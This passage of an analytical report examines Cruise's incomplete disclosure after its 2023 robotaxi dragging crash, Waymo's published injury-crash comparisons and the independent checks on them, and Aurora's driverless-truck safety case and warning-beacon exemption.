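Cruise was initially inclined to fight, and its head of government affairs argued that the company could prove it had shown the full video. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, answered that the DMV had credibility and that "The word of Cruise employees won't be trusted." The department no longer trusted Cruise to be honest, so the company would have had trouble getting even a true account of the meeting believed. Bleich proposed hiring outside investigators, and Cruise retained Quinn Emanuel the next day.

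### Whether Cruise meant to deceive

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It concluded that the evidence reviewed so far did not establish that anyone had tried to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that a company planning to hide the dragging from the DMV would probably not have sent the full video to NHTSA and played it for city officials on the same day.

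The argument is good evidence against a coordinated plan to hide the footage, but weaker evidence against a decision to keep quiet and hope that nobody noticed. Two interviewees who had not been in the DMV meeting said they had heard that a colleague was relieved afterwards, and one recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet". The evidence also had gaps. A search of Wood's computer could not establish which video he had played, though one Cruise attendee agreed with the DMV that it was not the full one. Fortune (2024) noted that the investigation also could not determine what Cruise's remote assistance team saw that night. Notes from Cruise's earlier review suggest that one of two operators saw the car pulling over, but Quinn Emanuel learned of them only after Cruise's mass layoffs, and neither gave an interview.

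The conclusion about intent also covers only Cruise's dealings with regulators. Cruise's leaders knew that their statement to the press was incomplete and chose not to correct it, and internet problems don't explain that choice. The vice president for communications wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". That may be legally true, but riders and pedestrians got most of their information from the press.

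On November 14, 2024, the US Attorney's Office in San Francisco announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The admission went further than Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that intent was not established, but it concerned what the company filed with NHTSA, so it does not settle what Wood and his colleagues intended in the meetings.

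### Departures and penalties

Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide within days of the suspension and recalled 950 driving systems in November to correct the software. Vogt resigned on November 19. In December, nine more people left, including leaders of the legal, government affairs and safety teams, and the company cut 24% of its staff. In its statement on the report, Cruise accepted all the findings and said it was "profoundly remorseful" for the woman's injuries and for breaching the trust of regulators, the media and the public.

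The Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the passenger service, ordered Cruise on December 1 to explain why it should not be punished for withholding information. The possible fine was $1.5 million (Liedtke, 2023, *GM's Mary Barra set on 'righting the ship' at Cruise*). Cruise offered $75,000, and the commission settled on $112,500 in June 2024. That September, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete crash reports.

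With the criminal fine, the penalties totaled about $2.1 million. Cruise lost that much every five or six hours in 2023, when its operating loss was $3.48 billion. Fines of this size would not deter a company that expected to gain a lot by staying quiet. The suspension and the loss of its leaders hurt Cruise far more.

### What replies on X can show

Cruise also addressed the public on X. In *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes* (2026), Testa, Ciacci and colleagues collected the company's 29 posts from October 2, 2023 to June 2024, along with 433 replies. Two researchers sorted the posts by strategy, such as blaming someone else, justifying what happened, or describing improvements. The team scored the replies with a dictionary that links words to feelings, and sorted them by theme.

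In early October, Cruise's posts mostly blamed the Nissan's driver. Around the suspension, the company added justifications and disclosed more, then stopped posting until March 2024. After that, it wrote mainly about innovation and corrective action. The researchers rated 59% of the replies positive, 21% negative and 20% neutral. Sentiment was positive in October, turned negative when Cruise resumed posting in the spring, and recovered from mid-May. The researchers proposed that defensive messages can help a company when blame is still unclear, and that messages about innovation help it rebuild trust later.

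The study cannot show that the posts had either effect, and Testa and colleagues call the relationships "associative rather than causal". The same events changed both Cruise's messages and what people wrote. About 63% of the replies came on the day of the suspension and October 27, leaving roughly 160 for all the other days, so the swings in 2024 are based on few replies. The people who replied had also chosen to follow the argument, and the study has no comparison group that saw different posts or none.

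Dictionary scoring can also count a sarcastic reply about "trust" as trust. The researchers' own sorting by theme gives a less flattering picture of early October, when the largest themes were blame for the self-driving car (27%), blame for humans (20%) and requests for more information (18%).

Even if the early posts did win people over, they did so by leaving out the dragging, so the trust they gained was not based on what the car actually did. The study's practical advice is more sensible than its theory: companies should contact regulators quickly and avoid assigning blame before the facts are clear.

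### What ended Cruise

The popular view that concealment, rather than the crash, ended the company has some merit. All three penalties punished Cruise for its reporting rather than its driving. In August 2023, about six weeks before the crash, a Cruise robotaxi had collided with a fire truck that was using its siren and red lights. The DMV asked Cruise to cut its fleet by half and let the rest keep driving, according to InsideEVs. If Cruise had explained the dragging on October 3, the DMV might have responded similarly.

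But the dragging was serious in itself, because it came from software that the whole fleet shared. The DMV also learned of the dragging and Cruise's silence about it at the same time, so the timing of the suspension doesn't show which mattered more. The department's conditions for reinstatement are more informative. Three of the eight concerned disclosure, and the other five concerned the cause of the car's behavior, the risk it posed, and changes to the technology, safety procedures and training.

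NHTSA's conduct supports the same conclusion. It had the full video from the afternoon of October 3 but still opened an investigation on October 16 into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, citing three other incidents as well. An official told Cruise that many at the agency were concerned that "you didn't stay stopped". San Francisco also had long-running objections. The City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) applauded the suspension and repeated an earlier call to reverse the unlimited expansion of all companies' robotaxis.

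Cruise would probably still have faced a recall and some kind of pause if it had been open about the crash. Its silence turned a software fault into a dispute about honesty, which a software update could not fix, and led to the loss of the managers who would have had to negotiate its return.

GM, not a regulator, closed the company more than a year later. In December 2023, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, was still set on "righting the ship", Liedtke reported. Cruise sent out cars with human drivers to map streets in April 2024 and was soon testing its software again in Phoenix with safety drivers. That July, GM shelved the Origin, a Cruise vehicle designed without a steering wheel. On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop paying for robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since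 2016 and expected to save over $1 billion a year. It moved the technical work to driver assistance for the cars it sells.

GM's explanation needs some discounting, because a parent company has good reason to attribute such a decision to budgets rather than scandal. But the losses were real, and Cruise incurred them in a year when it carried passengers until late October. The suspension weakened the business case by keeping Cruise off the road while Waymo expanded. The evidence best supports the explanation that Cruise lost its permit because of the software fault and the incomplete account, and that GM then declined to fund the years Cruise would have needed to catch up.

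## Waymo's published crash data and the outside checks on it

Cruise's briefings failed to tell officials what its robotaxi had done, and they found out only later. Waymo has tried to make its record easier to check. It publishes its driverless mileage, a list of the crashes it counts and a comparison with human drivers on its Safety Impact page, and updates them as new federal crash reports come out. Up to June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human in the driver's seat). Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

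### How Waymo arrives at 82%

Waymo starts with the crash reports it must file with NHTSA. It counts a crash as an injury crash if the report alleges any injury to anyone, inside or outside the Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle. If a robotaxi braked oddly and caused two other cars to collide, it would not appear in the data, but police records would not list a human driver who did the same either. Waymo also leaves out cars waiting in a legal parking space. The comparison covers only ordinary streets, so it excludes the freeway incidents that led California to act in November 2026.

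The human benchmark comes from state records of police-reported crashes in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and divides the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles people drove. It counts vehicles rather than crashes because a collision between two human drivers involves two human-driven vehicles, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver involves only one Waymo. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower number would overstate its crash rate relative to human drivers by about three-quarters.

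Waymo then adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive. Suppose people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice per million in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. They average three crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of five, because that is how often people would crash if they drove the same mix of streets.

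The last adjustment accounts for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so the adjustment multiplies the reported rate for human drivers by 1 / (1 − 0.32) = 1.47.

Multiplying each city's published rates by its mileage gives the number of injury crashes that human drivers would have had and the number that Waymo had:

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Human injury crashes per million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's injury crashes |
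|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 180 | 52 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 6.71 | 553 | 55 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 167 | 58 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 68 | 11 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 56 | 7 |
| Total | 271.3 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 |

Waymo had 183 injury crashes, 841 (82%) fewer than the expected 1,024. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the expected crashes but less than a third of the miles, so the total depends heavily on the accuracy of that city's benchmark.

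Waymo gives each figure a 95% confidence interval, which assumes that crashes happen independently and at a steady rate. A fleet that had 183 crashes could by chance have had anywhere from about 157 to 212, which puts the reduction between 79% and 85%. Random variation in the human figures adds almost nothing to the interval because they come from billions of miles.

The interval accounts only for chance, however. Waymo acknowledges that it has no easy way to calculate the uncertainty in the 32% correction, and that underreporting may differ from city to city. Without the correction, the expected number of crashes falls to 696 and the reduction to 74%, a larger change than chance could plausibly produce. Waymo makes no such correction for the two more serious kinds of crash, and the results are at least as good. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were down 82%. For crashes in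 which police recorded a serious injury or a death, Waymo's published rates work out to three, against about 58 expected.

### Intersections and rear-end collisions

Waymo also divides its crashes into 11 types. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, or 1.49 per million miles. Waymo had 15, or 0.06 per million, a reduction of 96%. Because 15 is a small number, chance affects this result more than it affects the total. The plausible range is 8 to 25 crashes, or a reduction of 94% to 98%. Waymo calculates that it avoided 841 crashes in total, 389 of them at intersections.

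The benefit is much smaller for rear-end collisions. Waymo had 88 that caused injuries where human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of 48%. Rear-end collisions now make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. The published table does not separate those in which the Waymo hit another vehicle from those in which another vehicle hit the Waymo.

### The Insurance Institute's check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published its own comparison of robotaxi and human crashes in July 2026. Waymo raises the human crash count to account for crashes that people don't report. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, instead removed the robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported.

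The researchers took the federal reports on automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. The 1,692 records covered 977 incidents, because companies had often filed several reports about the same one. The researchers discarded 239 incidents (24.5%), including 107 in which a person had been driving and some that were not crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on the car. Two more had no usable narrative. For each of the remaining 736, the researchers read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company's fame. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 and counted all of these as reportable.

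Waymo cars with nobody in the driver's seat had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, but nobody recorded injury severity for seven Waymo crashes. If all seven involved injuries, the reduction would be 72%.

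| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result is no evidence either way. Average human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over that distance, and Waymo had two.

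San Francisco matters more because the Institute and Waymo disagree about how often people crash there. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers across the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, or about 4.6 before the correction for unreported crashes, which is still more than three times as high. Waymo weights its benchmark toward the dense streets where its cars do most of their driving. That makes it the better match, so the Institute's 35% probably understates Waymo's advantage in the city, but the gap shows how much the choice of area can change the human crash rate used for comparison.

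Waymo told Claims Journal (2026) that the Institute's data validated Waymo's earlier analysis. Both analyses show a reduction of about 80% in injury crashes, but the match is partly a coincidence. The Institute's rates are less than half of Waymo's for both humans and robotaxis, because it applied a stricter test to the robotaxis and no correction to the humans. Still, finding a large reduction with two different methods is better evidence than finding it by using the same method twice.

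The Institute also separated the two kinds of rear-end crash. In two-vehicle collisions, Waymo's cars ran into the car ahead twice, 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended a Waymo 13 times, 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers, but the confidence interval just includes no difference. Most of the crashes Google reported in 2015 also involved another driver hitting its car from behind.

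### What the outside checks still take from Waymo

The Institute paid for its study. The figures for human drivers came from state and federal records, but the Waymo figures came from Waymo, which counted the miles and wrote the crash descriptions that the researchers judged. Teoh and colleagues found that companies across the industry had redacted part of nearly every description and all of a few.

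A company's wording can influence how outsiders classify a crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had an AI model read the crash descriptions in every company's federal reports and decide which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the coded data on points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle. The model reached the same conclusion from the written descriptions in only seven of them. The Institute's researchers also worked from written descriptions, so their finding that Waymos rarely hit other vehicles is less secure than their estimate of the overall crash rate.

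Their test of what a reasonable person would report is also debatable. They checked it against the federal data, which mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the "noes". They took this as a sign that they had, if anything, counted too many crashes. But 16% of the 577 "noes" is about 92 crashes, which brings the total with police involvement to roughly 180, slightly more than the 159 they counted. Raising Waymo's rate in proportion would reduce its advantage from 68% to about 64%, so the conclusion still holds.

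Jang's own comparison uses the types of crashes that automated vehicles and human drivers have, rather than mileage. Among driverless vehicles from 2021 to 2024, about four-fifths of them Waymo's, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half the share among human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. This fits Waymo's claim about intersections, although a comparison of shares cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

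*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used another human benchmark, drivers working for Uber and other ride-hailing services in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than those drivers, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often. The method therefore did not simply favor driverless cars, and the company with the worse result, Cruise, lost its permit around the time of the study.

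### The company's papers and the insurance claims

Waymo's researchers have published their method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* covered 7.1 million miles to October 2023 and found that Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. Their 2025 paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, extended this to 56.7 million miles. It found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%, and no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse than people.

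Peer reviewers can judge whether a method is sound, but they don't normally audit a company's mileage records. Outsiders can check Waymo's figures because it publishes the inputs. Anyone can download the miles by city, the federal report number of each crash counted, and the mileage for each small square of the map, which Waymo uses to adjust the benchmark. Zip codes disappeared from Waymo's file when NHTSA removed them from its reporting form in June 2025, and returned after NHTSA restored them that September.

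Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on a different measure, how often other people claimed against the driver's liability insurance. Claims don't depend on anyone calling the police, and they come closer than crash counts to showing who was responsible. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. A second study, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. In the same study, the reductions were 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment.

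Swiss Re led the first study, but Waymo researchers co-authored both and Waymo published the second, so they are joint work, not outside checks. Even the Insurance Institute has some connection to Waymo, because Teoh and Kidd helped researchers from Waymo, Swiss Re and elsewhere write the checklist of good practice that Waymo follows in its comparisons. Such collaboration is normal in a small field, and a shared checklist probably makes the studies better, but an assumption that all its writers accept could go unchallenged.

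### Why the mileage matters

Of the 159 crashes that the Institute counted, 89 were Waymo's, 50 were Cruise's, 10 were Zoox's and 10 were other companies'. The Institute did not have mileage for the companies other than Waymo, so it could not calculate their crash rates. Human drivers have ten police-reported crashes in about 2.5 million miles, so Zoox's ten would be a bad record over one million miles and a very good one over ten million.

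Waymo's published mileage is its own count. But to account for the whole reduction in injury crashes, Waymo would need to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold, which would be hard to hide because it also charges the cars, bills passengers and reports to regulators in the cities where it operates. Smaller errors are possible but would matter little.

In a letter to NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) asked the agency to require companies to report monthly mileage by location instead of relying on voluntary disclosure. It also asked for one up-to-date record for each crash and a ban on redacting whole narratives. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey said the results showed that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the present system could not keep track of a large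 expansion. Three researchers read every narrative by hand, covering 736 crashes, and Waymo drove more miles in the first half of 2026 than in the whole period they studied.

### Objections and replies

Waymo's total combines miles driven by every version of its software since the driverless service began, so it could hide a recent decline in safety. Waymo replies that the newest miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the miles into small groups would leave too few crashes in each to analyze.

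Subtracting Waymo's published totals for December 2025 from those for June 2026 gives a rough test of whether its safety record is declining. The difference is about 92 million miles in the four cities that both editions cover. Waymo's cars had about 54 injury crashes over those miles, or 0.59 per million miles, compared with 0.71 before. But they were also driving on streets where people crash less, so their advantage over human drivers stayed at 82%. A steady average doesn't rule out a serious fault in a rare situation, such as the driving through construction zones that led to Waymo's 2026 recall.

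Waymo chose to compare its cars with the average human driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that doing better than that average does not by itself make a robotaxi safe. Waymo answers that it is measuring the change from driving as it is now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. That is a fair reason, and the benchmark suits a city deciding whether robotaxis will reduce injuries, but it is less useful to a careful driver deciding whether to take one home.

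Waymo's benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. Adjusting for it seems to improve Waymo's comparison with human drivers. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a study on the company's site, found that people driving in the same places and at the same times as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population. Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than that adjusted benchmark.

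Robotaxis drive to pickups empty, so many of their crashes involve a car with no one inside to injure. In the Institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymos in driverless crashes had no occupants. Jang found that about 44% of police-reportable-level crashes involving an occupied automated vehicle caused an injury, compared with 14% for an empty one and 66% for human drivers. Empty cars explained about 42% of the apparent difference between automated vehicles and human drivers in how often a crash caused an injury.

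Robotaxis sometimes drive with no one aboard to be injured, which weakens the injury figures as a measure of driving skill. Waymo's best reply is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. Empty cars do spare people from injury, but if robotaxis add many empty trips, the extra traffic could cancel some of the gain.

**There are too few deaths to judge whether Waymo has fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers.** Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among automated vehicles in the period they studied. But at the human rate in their data, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced 1.1 fatal crashes on average, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of none.

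At the same rate, 271 million miles would produce about six. That is enough to start to learn something, though a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have about a 6% chance of two or fewer. Waymo does not publish a separate rate for deaths and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It counts deaths among serious injuries, where its record is very good.

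Waymo also ran fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona through its simulator. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging, but it depends on the company's own simulator. It is also still true, as two RAND researchers pointed out in 2016, that a fleet has to drive more miles to establish its rate of deaths than its rate of less severe outcomes. And analysts noted in Quartz (2026) that all of this evidence comes from city streets Waymo had mapped in advance.

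### What Waymo has kept private

Waymo calls the openness of its safety page "unprecedented", and it is hard to name a competitor that is nearly as open with crash data. Waymo has been less willing to show how its service handles problems.

In January 2022, Waymo sued the California DMV to stop it from releasing parts of the company's application for a driverless permit. Someone had requested the documents under the state's public records law and objected to the department's redactions. The disputed passages included how Waymo handles emergencies and what it does if a car leaves its operating domain. Waymo argued that these were trade secrets that competitors could exploit, and that releasing them would make companies less candid with regulators. A Sacramento judge granted an injunction that February.

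The argument about candor has some force, since a regulator needs companies to hand over unflattering details. The DMV could judge the full text, but everyone else, including residents of the streets where the cars would drive, had to rely on the department's judgment. The crash statistics Waymo has since published do not fill this gap, because they show how often things went wrong but not how the company had planned to respond.

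Remote assistance is also hard to judge from the published data. Waymo's safety page cites an outside audit that found the program in line with good industry practice, but the page does not say how many requests are made or how many people answer them.

The federal crash reports add to the confusion. Cruise and Waymo both used remote staff, but when their driverless cars crashed, Cruise reported a remote operator and Waymo reported no operator. A reader comparing the reports could easily conclude that only Cruise's cars had human help. The form also does not distinguish between advising a car and steering it remotely, and the Institute's letter asked NHTSA to separate the two.

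At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, testified that the company's remote staff guide the cars but do not drive them. Under questioning from Senator Ed Markey, Peña acknowledged that some of these staff work in the Philippines.

The crash rates describe the service as it runs, so they measure the software and the staff together. This does not make them wrong, but a rate achieved with enough people on call may not last if the fleet grows faster than the staff or if a failed connection cuts the cars off from the people supporting them. Outsiders cannot estimate from the published data how much the rate would change.

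## Aurora's driverless trucks: publishing the conditions for launch

Aurora, which makes the software and sensors for driverless heavy trucks, sought trust at an earlier stage than Waymo did with its crash figures, by publishing an outline of the argument it would have to complete before it removed the driver. Chris Urmson, who had publicly listed the limits of Google's cars, co-founded the company and runs it.

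Freight trucks carry no passengers, so Aurora mainly had to convince freight carriers, officials and its shareholders. The shareholders bore a $201 million loss in the third quarter of 2025 alone, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025).

### The safety case

Aurora released its Safety Case Framework in August 2021. Its top claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The framework divides that claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test or document. Companies in aviation and nuclear power had long used safety cases, but Aurora noted at the time that they were not yet the norm for self-driving vehicles.

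Aurora's claims cover how well the truck drives, what it does when something breaks and how it withstands threats such as hacking. They also cover the company's own conduct, so some of the evidence concerns staff. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework development and tailoring* mentions internal audits of whether they follow company procedures.

Aurora builds a separate safety case for each use of its trucks. While a safety driver is aboard, much of the case rests on how the company hires and trains drivers and whether they can take control in time. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), published shortly before the launch, explains that these claims no longer apply once the driver leaves. Other claims then have to cover everything the driver used to catch, so years of supervised hauling under a completed safety case did not settle whether the trucks could run alone.

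### How a claim closes

One claim, in illustrative wording, is that a truck stays safe when rain or dust fouls its sensors. The safety report describes the equipment and procedure involved. Aurora's long-range lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, can track objects more than 450 meters away. At its usual 65 mph, the truck covers 29 meters a second, so it has about 15 seconds' warning of an object at that distance. Dirt that cut the range to 150 meters would reduce the warning to about five seconds.

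The claim therefore depends on several smaller ones. The truck must detect that its sensors have lost range. Nozzles on each sensor must clear the dirt, and if they fail, the truck must slow down or pull over using whatever it can still sense. Remote assistance staff must learn that it has stopped. Engineers turn each smaller claim into a requirement with a pass mark, such as how much range the sensors may lose before the truck has to react. They test it in simulation, on a track or on the road, and if the truck passes, they file the evidence and close the claim.

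If a test fails, Aurora can fix the fault or restrict where the truck goes. It keeps its trucks off icy roads, for example, because it has not designed them to handle ice. Aurora's Safety Review Board, a group of its senior leaders, can also accept the remaining risk. Engineers in every industry accept some risk, because otherwise they could build nothing. A closed safety case can therefore contain failed tests, and outsiders cannot see how many there were or how serious they were.

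The same board decides whether to launch. Aurora says the decision requires "an acceptable level of performance" but gives no number. Aurora's May 2025 post *Updating our driverless operations* puts the size of its safety case at nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests, which shows how much work the company did but not how hard the tests were.

Aurora did publish one result in the safety report. It simulated fatal crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route from 2018 to 2022. In 29 of them, Aurora's software could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and in simulation it prevented all 29. This is good evidence that the software avoids mistakes that tired or distracted people make. But re-running human crashes cannot reveal mistakes that only software would make, such as Cruise's robotaxi pulling over with a woman underneath it.

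### Percentages and dates

Aurora gave investors two progress figures. The Autonomy Readiness Measure, which tracked how much of the safety case Aurora had completed, stood at 93% in mid-January 2024, according to slides by Aurora (2024). The Autonomy Performance Indicator tracked how much of their hauling the trucks could do without on-site help. The second figure matters to carriers with deliveries to make, but a truck could go months without needing help and still be dangerous in a rare situation.

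The readiness figure is also easy to misread. At 93%, Aurora was still 15 months from launching. Its rival Kodiak reported the same percentage for its long-haul safety case in September 2026 and planned to launch by the end of that year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). Each company writes its own claims and decides how to count them, so the two figures are hard to compare. The last few claims may also be the hardest. A listed company can be sued for lying to its shareholders, which is a reason to believe that Aurora reported its count honestly, but not that the count measured the right things.

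Aurora's launch dates were simpler to check. In November 2022, Aurora (2022) said it was "squarely focused" on launching by the end of 2024. Two years later, it moved the date to April 2025 and planned to begin with a single driverless truck, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q3 2024 earnings summary*. It kept to that plan almost exactly, with first runs in April and a public launch on May 1.

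The four-month delay counts slightly in Aurora's favor. Texas did not require authorization for driverless trucks in 2024, so no official would have stopped the company from launching on time with a few safety case claims still open. Outsiders can't tell, though, whether the safety case held up the launch or something more ordinary did, such as late hardware.

### The first runs and their limits

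Aurora's first driverless service ran between Dallas and Houston for Uber Freight and the carrier Hirschbach Motor Lines, with an observer in the back seat on some trips. Aurora limited the service to daylight and good weather, with sustained winds no higher than 25 mph and gusts no higher than 35 mph.

The safety report should have been clearer about these limits. Its main list of operating conditions included night driving, light to medium rain and roads in three states, but the list covered what Aurora expected its trucks to do "at launch and as we progress our technology in 2025". The company was also running supervised trucks on longer routes. A reader who took the list to describe the driverless trucks on their first day would have overestimated what they could do. Only a later page says that driverless operation in bad weather was still to come.

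Aurora has since lifted most of the limits. In October 2025 it opened a 600-mile driverless route from Fort Worth to El Paso (Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter*, 2025). By early 2026 it was running on ten routes in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, and had added night and fog driving, according to the stock-news summary *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles*.

### PACCAR asks for a person in the seat

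On May 16, 2025, about two weeks after the launch, Urmson announced that the observer would move from the back of the cab to the driver's seat. PACCAR, which built the Peterbilt trucks Aurora was using, had asked for the change "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform", as Trucking Dive quoted him. Urmson wrote that Aurora was confident the trucks did not need the change, but had respected the request of a long-time partner. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) noted that the Peterbilt logo was missing from the front of Aurora's first driverless truck.

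Neither company explained publicly which parts were at issue. PACCAR may have known something about them that worried it, or it may have wanted less exposure if a truck with its parts crashed. Aurora's published criteria didn't help readers tell which, because they described the kinds of evidence Aurora had collected, not what it showed about a particular component.

The observer's purpose is also unclear. Aurora said its software remained responsible for all the driving, including pulling over, but Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the person could intervene if needed. If the observer could intervene, they were effectively a safety driver; otherwise, adding them did little to improve safety.

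Aurora kept counting these trips as driverless. It had driven about 6,000 driverless miles when PACCAR made its request. The total passed 100,000 in early October 2025 and 250,000 in January 2026, and had reached 440,000 by June, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). In May 2026, Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) still said that its next trucks would make it possible to run without the "partner-requested observer". Nearly all the miles up to then therefore had a person in the driver's seat, so Aurora's figure is not comparable with Waymo's rider-only miles.

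The safety record is good but short. In October 2025 Aurora reported no collisions "attributed" to its system, the same narrow test of fault that Google applied in 2015. Even a count of all crashes would be weak evidence of safety so far, because human drivers would have a better than 40% chance of covering 250,000 miles without a crash. That chance is probably higher on freeways, where people crash less often per mile.

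### The warning triangles

A trucker who stops on a highway or its shoulder must get out and set up reflective triangles or flares around the vehicle. A driverless truck has nobody aboard to do this. In 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which also had a trucking program then, asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US truck-safety agency, to let them use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead for five years.

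FMCSA refused the exemption in December 2024. The companies had asked for it to cover other firms and variants of the beacon, and the agency found that they had provided too little data and detail about the devices to support such a broad exemption. The agency also pointed out that warning triangles stand behind the truck, according to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*. The beacons sit on the cab, with a long trailer between them and traffic approaching from behind.

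Aurora sued on January 10, 2025. It argued that the agency had ignored evidence that beacons were at least as safe as triangles, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA sued over warning-device exemption denial*. The companies also said they had offered far more data for beacons than the government had for triangles. They may well be right, but they had the burden of proof because they were asking the agency to waive an existing rule.

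The new administration kept fighting the lawsuit for most of 2025. In early October, the Senate confirmed Derek Barrs as head of FMCSA, and the next week the agency gave Aurora a waiver. Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) reported that Aurora moved to drop its case. The waiver lasted three months, and under its terms the agency would reissue it unless Aurora broke the conditions or a safety problem emerged. The last renewal ran to October 9, 2026.

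Aurora applied again for a five-year exemption in April 2026. By then it could report that 34 trucks had driven more than 500,000 miles under the waiver without a crash while the beacons were on, but the beacons had been on for a total of nearly ten hours, according to Truck Driver News. The ten hours are the relevant figure, and they are weak evidence because few trucks of any kind get hit in that much time on the shoulder.

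FMCSA granted the exemption effective October 7, 2026. Other companies with equivalent trucks can use it if they notify the agency and show that they meet the conditions. *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) lists those conditions. The beacons must meet brightness standards, have backup power and come on within five minutes of a stop. The trucks may not carry hazardous materials, and operators must report certain crashes within five days.

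The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, objected that the tests covered too narrow a range of weather, light and traffic. Other critics worried about curves, hills and angles at which the trailer would hide the lights. The agency concluded from Aurora's studies and test data that, with the new conditions in place, the beacons would be at least as safe as triangles, and noted that nobody would have to walk into traffic to place them.

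The 2026 exemption answered part of the 2024 objection by specifying the lights in detail. The first waiver is harder to explain by evidence. Aurora received it a week after the agency's leadership changed, before the company had any record of using the beacons under a waiver. Nothing suggests that the safety case or the readiness percentages influenced either decision. The agency was evaluating the lights, and it required crash reports instead of relying on the company's word.

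### Who reads the safety case

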